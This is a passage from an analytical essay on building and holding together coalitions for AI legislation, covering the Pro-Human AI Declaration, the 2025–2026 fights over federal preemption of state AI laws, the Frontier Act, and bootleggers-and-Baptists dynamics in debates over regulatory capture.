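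Part of the problem with power disappears if a slowdown comes from a law, as Amodei proposed in November, and not from a private deal. The rest depends on which companies the law slows. The leaders stay ahead if every company has to stop training, but the others can catch up if only the leaders have to wait. Suppose that the leaders produce a new generation of models every six months and that a 75-day wait stretches this to about eight and a half. In 17 months, they would produce two generations, while a rival outside the rule would produce almost three. David Bellamy told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind, so with these invented numbers, it would nearly catch up. The real effect would be smaller, because Amodei's proposal lets companies do other research during the wait.

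Having more companies at the frontier helps with concentrated power but makes safety harder. Regulators have more companies to supervise, and a leader with close rivals has less time to be careful. If one of those rivals publishes its weights, the dispute about recalling models arises again.

Whom a slowdown serves may also depend on what happens to state laws and lawsuits. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to do more in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both terms suit someone who fights present harms in state legislatures and courts. Zvi strongly agrees with them for frontier models, but sees room for federal law to override the states on deepfakes and child safety. His near-term partners care a great deal about those subjects, so they should ask about federal override before they endorse a joint bill.

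### Using the questions on a draft

An organiser can ask each side separately who the rule should apply to, how strict it should be, and what event should end it. If the answers match, the sides' reasons don't matter much.

If the two sides differ about how strict the rule should be, a number in between may satisfy both, but only if the rule still works at that number. Someone who wants 90 days to study a new model gains little from 14 days, but someone who wants four inspectors probably gains something from two. If the sides differ about who the rule should cover, the organiser can usually write two rules, such as a licence requirement for the most capable models and a separate duty for anyone who uses AI to make decisions about people.

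Disagreements about when a measure should end are easier to miss, because nobody has to face them when the law passes. One remedy is to give each reason a separate provision with its own end condition. A waiting period could last until developers pass agreed safety tests, and a separate programme for displaced workers could last until employment recovers. Each side could then keep its own protection without opposing the other's success. A single rule that lasts until both sides are satisfied would be simpler, but it might never end, and the side that was satisfied first would soon want to withdraw its support.

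Some conflicts will still remain. A person who wants a copy of the newest model that no company or government can ever take away can't agree on open weights with a person who thinks such copies should never exist, however well Moonshot filters its training data. They should leave open weights out of their joint bill and argue about them separately, since both can vote to protect whistleblowers without giving way on that issue.

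## Holding a coalition together during bargaining

Passing a bill strains a coalition more than writing a joint statement does, even when the partners have agreed to protect whistleblowers and argue about open weights separately. People who sign a statement can ask for "oversight" without saying whose, and they don't have to rank their demands. A bill needs definitions, penalties and a budget, as well as the votes of legislators who want something in return. Those legislators can offer a deal that suits one partner and leaves the others worse off. In the United States since 2025, they have most often wanted preemption, a national law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter.

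### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, tried to build a much wider coalition in January 2026. It gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel, including union representatives, religious leaders, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement. They didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The institute deliberately left out the AI industry, whose executives had attended its 2017 conference at Asilomar. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions.

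The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. Its 33 principles (Dawn reported 34) fall into five groups: human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of children and relationships, personal freedom, and the responsibility of AI companies for harm. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists early supporters including Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. People associated with each outlook on AI also signed, among them Yoshua Bengio and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of technology companies' power. By December the website listed 908 people and 313 organisations.

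Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) didn't commit its signatories to much. In the copy on the institute's own site, they agree only with "the spirit" of its 33 principles. None of the principles mentions discrimination, which is odd for a document about harms from AI. The drafters may have left it out because progressives and conservatives disagree so sharply about how the law should treat it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, signed but published its own statement alongside, in which it added discriminatory outcomes, workers' civil rights, collective bargaining and copyright, and refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

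The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Eighty per cent chose human control with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. But respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026) and didn't have to say what they would give up for oversight, so the poll has the same limitation as the declaration.

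### Which principles could become law

Some of the principles are nearly specific enough to put in a bill. Others are easy to sign only because each signatory can read them differently:

| Principle | What legislators would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Label AI content that people could mistake for human work | Who adds the label, and what happens if someone removes it |
| Test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts | Which chatbots, and what counts as failing |
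| No legal personhood for AI | Very little |
| An off-switch for powerful AI | Which systems, and who may order a shutdown |
| No AI monopolies | Whether to break up companies, publish model weights or exempt small firms |
| Share AI's prosperity broadly | Whether through taxes, wages or cheaper goods |
| AI must not curtail freedom of speech | Whether a rule against discriminatory output does so |
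| Independent safety standards | Who writes them, and whether states can go further |

The first four still need substantial drafting, but a conservative and a union official could do it together without much trouble. The last four concern their central disagreements. The Federal Trade Commission has already taken a side on free speech. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission proposed a policy statement that month warning that companies which design chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs might be breaking the law against unfair or deceptive practices. One signatory could cite the principle on liberty to support the commission while another cites the principle on trustworthiness to oppose it.

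Several bills now resemble the declaration's more specific principles. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to suspend or shut them down. A bipartisan pair of senators introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 to protect minors who use companion chatbots. Neither has become law, and the declaration may have had little influence on either. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, already contained a shutdown requirement.

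Illinois passed a law that fits the principle on independent oversight. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers to have outside audits. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse it. The new law that most clearly matches a principle therefore had a company's backing, although the New Orleans meeting had excluded companies.

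The institute has since helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and lists policy coordination as one of its tasks. This coordination could lead to joint lobbying for particular bills. So far, though, the declaration's supporters have been most visibly on the same side when trying to stop something.

### Many reasons to oppose preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The case for some national rule is reasonable, because a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one law than fifty, and a model's dangers aren't confined to one state. But the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones, and an unusually wide range of groups objected.

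The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects some of the objections. Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year moratorium, which would block state laws without setting a national policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and receiving money for broadband. In a joint letter, Common Sense Media, Encode AI and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected that the moratorium would weaken protections for children. Encode campaigns on AI safety, so it had reasons beyond child protection.

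The moratorium's supporters then tried to win over part of the opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cared especially about protecting children and musicians whose voices AI can copy. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a shorter moratorium that exempted some laws protecting both groups. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, critics replied that the exemptions were so vague that technology companies could challenge nearly any state law in court. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety rejected the compromise because it would still undermine state rules on self-driving vehicles. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

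This is about as good as an incompletely theorized agreement gets. A road safety group and a children's charity could agree that states should keep their powers without sharing a theory of AI or even a common opponent. It also helped that they only had to agree on voting no, because people can reject a bill for different reasons without having to write one that serves them all.

Supporters of preemption kept trying, and changed their offer as they went:

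| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | It met legal threats and stalled in the courts |
| March 2026 | Preemption attached to children's online safety bills | House Republican leaders and the White House pursued it |
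| June 2026 | A draft national AI law with a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | More than 130 groups opposed it |
| July 2026 | A narrower bill, the Frontier Act | It went to two House committees |
| November 2026 | A rewrite that would override only weaker state laws | Its Republican co-author hasn't agreed |

Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) attributes the omission of preemption from the defence bill to opposition from both parties. Members of the House had written to their leaders in November to oppose the attempt to include it and the expected executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The order covered part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that some MAGA Republicans opposed the order along with Democrats, and that attorneys general from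 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

### An offer that suits one partner

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It was the first serious attempt to win preemption by offering something that people who fear catastrophe badly wanted. The draft would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo regular independent audits, and given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

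Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, assesses this trade from the long-term side. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He accepts swapping state laws on catastrophic risk for a stronger federal one, but objects that the draft's wording would take away much more than those laws.

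The difficulty is deciding what counts as regulating "development". The draft's definition included training and fine-tuning a model, and Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court ruled that California's ban on selling certain pork was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate. Similarly, if a state required chatbot operators to protect children and companies could comply only by retraining their models, a court could treat the requirement as regulating development.

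Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse material, Colorado's law on automated decisions, and California's rule on disclosing training data. So artists and people facing discrimination would have lost state protections as part of a deal that gave the long-term side the audits it wanted.

He also describes an offer that might have split the opposition. If the sponsors could show that they would override only the state laws on frontier safety, he expected "an overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community to support the bill or become neutral, along with other opponents such as children's safety advocates. That is one well-placed participant's estimate and not a count. But it fits the reasons these groups have given, which also suggest who would be left over:

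| Opponents of preemption | Main reason | What would probably satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | States have acted on catastrophic risk and Congress hasn't | A federal law on frontier developers that is stronger than the state ones |
| Children's safety groups | States have rules on chatbots and online harm | A clear exemption for those rules |
| Road safety advocates | States regulate self-driving vehicles | A clear exemption for vehicles |
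| Consumer groups | Federal law may be too weak, and states may need to do more | A federal minimum that states can exceed |
| Unions | States protect working people | Leaving states free to regulate how companies develop and use AI |

Consumer groups and unions have the least to gain from a law that covers only frontier developers. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states" on workers' safety, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two weeks after the House draft came out, Demand Progress organised a letter against it from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU (*130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The signatories asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*,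 2026).

A consumer group has reason to care about a state law on biological weapons, partly because nobody can be sure where preemption ends until a court decides. According to the version of the letter on the website of Check My Ads, a watchdog group, a state attorney general with a small budget will hesitate to face years of litigation against very rich companies. A company could therefore be protected even from a state law that preemption doesn't override, and a consumer group can't rule out that risk by reading the exemptions carefully.

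### Who took the offer?

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which came close to the trade Bullock had suggested. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. The sponsors promise a uniform national standard in place of a "patchwork" of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

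Some people accepted the offer, or at least praised it. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption, but also wanted further improvements to the text. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a staff member of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both state and federal safety laws, urged Congress to act, though wanting a federal framework isn't the same as accepting preemption. Trahan and the other Democratic sponsors accepted the offer most clearly, giving up some state authority to get a bill that Republicans would put their names to.

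So the offer attracted individual supporters, but there's no good evidence that a whole section of the coalition changed sides. The offer also had little time to work. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced and lists nothing after that.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which changed what each side could get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and to add more incident reporting and audits. That is close to the federal floor the 130 groups had demanded. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

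In June the two sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a framework for AI had to be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress". Their compromise on preemption began to break down after the first such change. By Rawls's test, the compromise looks more like a modus vivendi than a shared commitment, at least on state power.

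People who refused the June draft can fairly say that waiting helped, though they don't have a law yet. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, or about 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than they have. A group that mainly wanted to protect state laws can live with a long stalemate, since those laws stay in force in the meantime, but one that expects superhuman AI in 2027 may feel that it has lost the audits because of the delay.

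### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies, as well as moral campaigners, have an interest in introducing AI rules or getting rid of them, and a coalition has to decide what to make of the companies' support. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was the laws in parts of the American South that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for a day.

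The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, which the bootleggers could not do. The bootleggers had money and a strong interest in keeping the law in place. Yandle thought regulation lasts when it has both kinds of support.

His account also helps to explain why a law takes the form it does. A Baptist would presumably be just as happy with a law that reduced drinking by some other means, but a bootlegger needs one that closes legal shops while people still want to drink. Similarly, in the 1970s, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported requiring new power stations to install equipment to remove sulphur, even if the stations burned cleaner coal. The air improved, but the rule also removed power companies' main reason to buy cleaner coal from other producers.

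A bootlegger's support doesn't show that a law is bad. Closing shops on Sundays may still reduce drinking. But a coalition should look at the details, because the interested party cares most about those and the moral campaigners may not be reading them.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

When Amodei set out his plan for frontier AI legislation on 30 November, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture". The term strictly means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks uses it slightly differently, to mean that a large company asks for rules its smaller rivals can't afford. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that those costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us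 plainly*).

The argument about fixed costs is sound because such costs, like a flat licence fee, weigh most on small firms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that, besides the money, start-ups lack the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can already use to get through a complicated certification process.

Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). In the longer text reproduced by The Code, he cites SB 53, which he says exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The law's basic duties do, however, also apply to smaller frontier developers. Amodei also wants regulators to test frontier models more rigorously than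 weaker ones, and to limit the pace of the best models without holding back companies that are catching up.

Limiting a law to the most capable models is a good answer for small firms, because a business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices wouldn't pay the fixed costs Sacks describes. It is weaker for a company trying to join the leaders, which would have to comply as soon as it succeeded, though that company would probably spend much more on computing power than on auditors. Amodei himself thinks the need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power, with or without regulation.

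VandeHei and Allen add that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. That is true, but it doesn't really rebut Sacks, because his complaint about small developers would become much stronger if legislators extended the rules to those models. A coalition can't defend a rule by saying both that it exempts small models and that small models are dangerous.

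Kahn replies that regulation and competition can coexist. Restaurants have to follow rules on food and labour, and large chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports having some rules, but it applies less well to an industry where only a few companies can afford to compete at the top anyway.

Yandle's account suggests looking at which parts of a proposal a company has worked out in most detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) did this for a framework that OpenAI published in 2026. It found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment institutions on which the rest of the framework depends. OpenAI may simply have found preemption easier to draft. But if Congress passed preemption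 first, companies would escape state laws before the federal replacement existed.

The plan to attach preemption to children's online safety bills fits Yandle's pattern even better. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that its backers hoped the children's bills would attract support from both parties. Parents would have supplied the moral case for a package whose preemption clause mattered most to technology companies. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, Blackburn's own draft from the same month combined a children's safety bill with protection for performers' voices and overrode only state laws that conflicted with it, which shows that these protections don't have to come with broad preemption.

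People who oppose regulation have commercial allies too. Free-market organisations such as Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). These groups want fewer rules on principle, and some AI companies have a financial reason to want the same. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was hypocritical, since he and others on the White House's AI team come from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It also asked whether Anthropic could express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. The answers to these questions would not show whether a particular rule is good.

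A more useful test is whether an AI company stays in the coalition when the part that benefits it is removed. The coalition could ask the company to endorse the audits and incident reports without preemption. Anthropic has partly passed this test in the states. Lau and colleagues reported in July that it had backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, while OpenAI preferred to align the states around a common baseline. The harder test will come in Congress, if Trahan's rewrite gives companies strict federal duties and leaves states free to add more.

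The declaration also includes the principle that AI companies must not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. Its signatories now include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He may well mean it, but a principle that both he and Public Citizen can sign doesn't settle whether Microsoft should take part in drafting the next bill.

### What partners can promise each other

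Coalition partners should discuss separate offers before any of them receives one. Each partner can write down one or two provisions that it won't trade away. A children's group might name state laws on chatbots, and a group worried about catastrophe might name independent audits. The others then promise not to endorse any bill that gives up one of these provisions.

Asking for neutrality is more realistic than asking for opposition. A safety group whose members think that audits could prevent a disaster won't spend its money fighting a bill that includes them, even if it promised to. But it might agree not to campaign for the bill, which would still be valuable. The partners should also decide what neutrality means, since a group can say nothing in public and still tell a senator in private that the bill is fine.

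Partners can also agree that anyone who receives a private offer will tell the others and wait, perhaps for ten days, before accepting it. That gives the rest of the coalition a chance to improve its own bill, as in the invented case where a security agency offered one side a better deal. Legislators can get around this by demanding an answer overnight, but a partner who has promised to wait at least has a reason to refuse.

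These promises have drawbacks. If each of 50 organisations names two provisions, there may be no bill left that anyone can support. Opponents may also learn where the coalition is likely to split. But keeping the lines secret is not obviously better. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause after critics said publicly exactly what was wrong with it.

An expiry date on preemption can protect partners from a bad bargain, but only if it comes soon enough. In the June draft, both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Bullock objected that states would lose the power to act from 2027 through 2029, when he expected the risks to become much harder to deny. A better clause might delay the freeze until the federal auditors are working, and end it early if the agency misses its deadlines. Companies would then have a reason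 to want the agency to succeed.

The coalition's own agreement needs a review date too, and the weeks after an election are a sensible time for it. A partner who accepted narrow preemption in July 2026 because nothing better could pass might reasonably ask for more in December. Discussing that at a scheduled review damages the coalition much less than learning from the press that a partner has been renegotiating.

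Finally, partners can publish what they disagree about. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute put its own statement next to the declaration, so no legislator can honestly claim that the institute thinks AI adoption is inevitable or the 33 principles are enough for workers. Opponents will quote such statements, but they would probably have found the disagreements anyway. A union member who can read in advance where her leaders differ from Steve Bannon is also less likely to feel tricked when they and Bannon take different sides on a bill.
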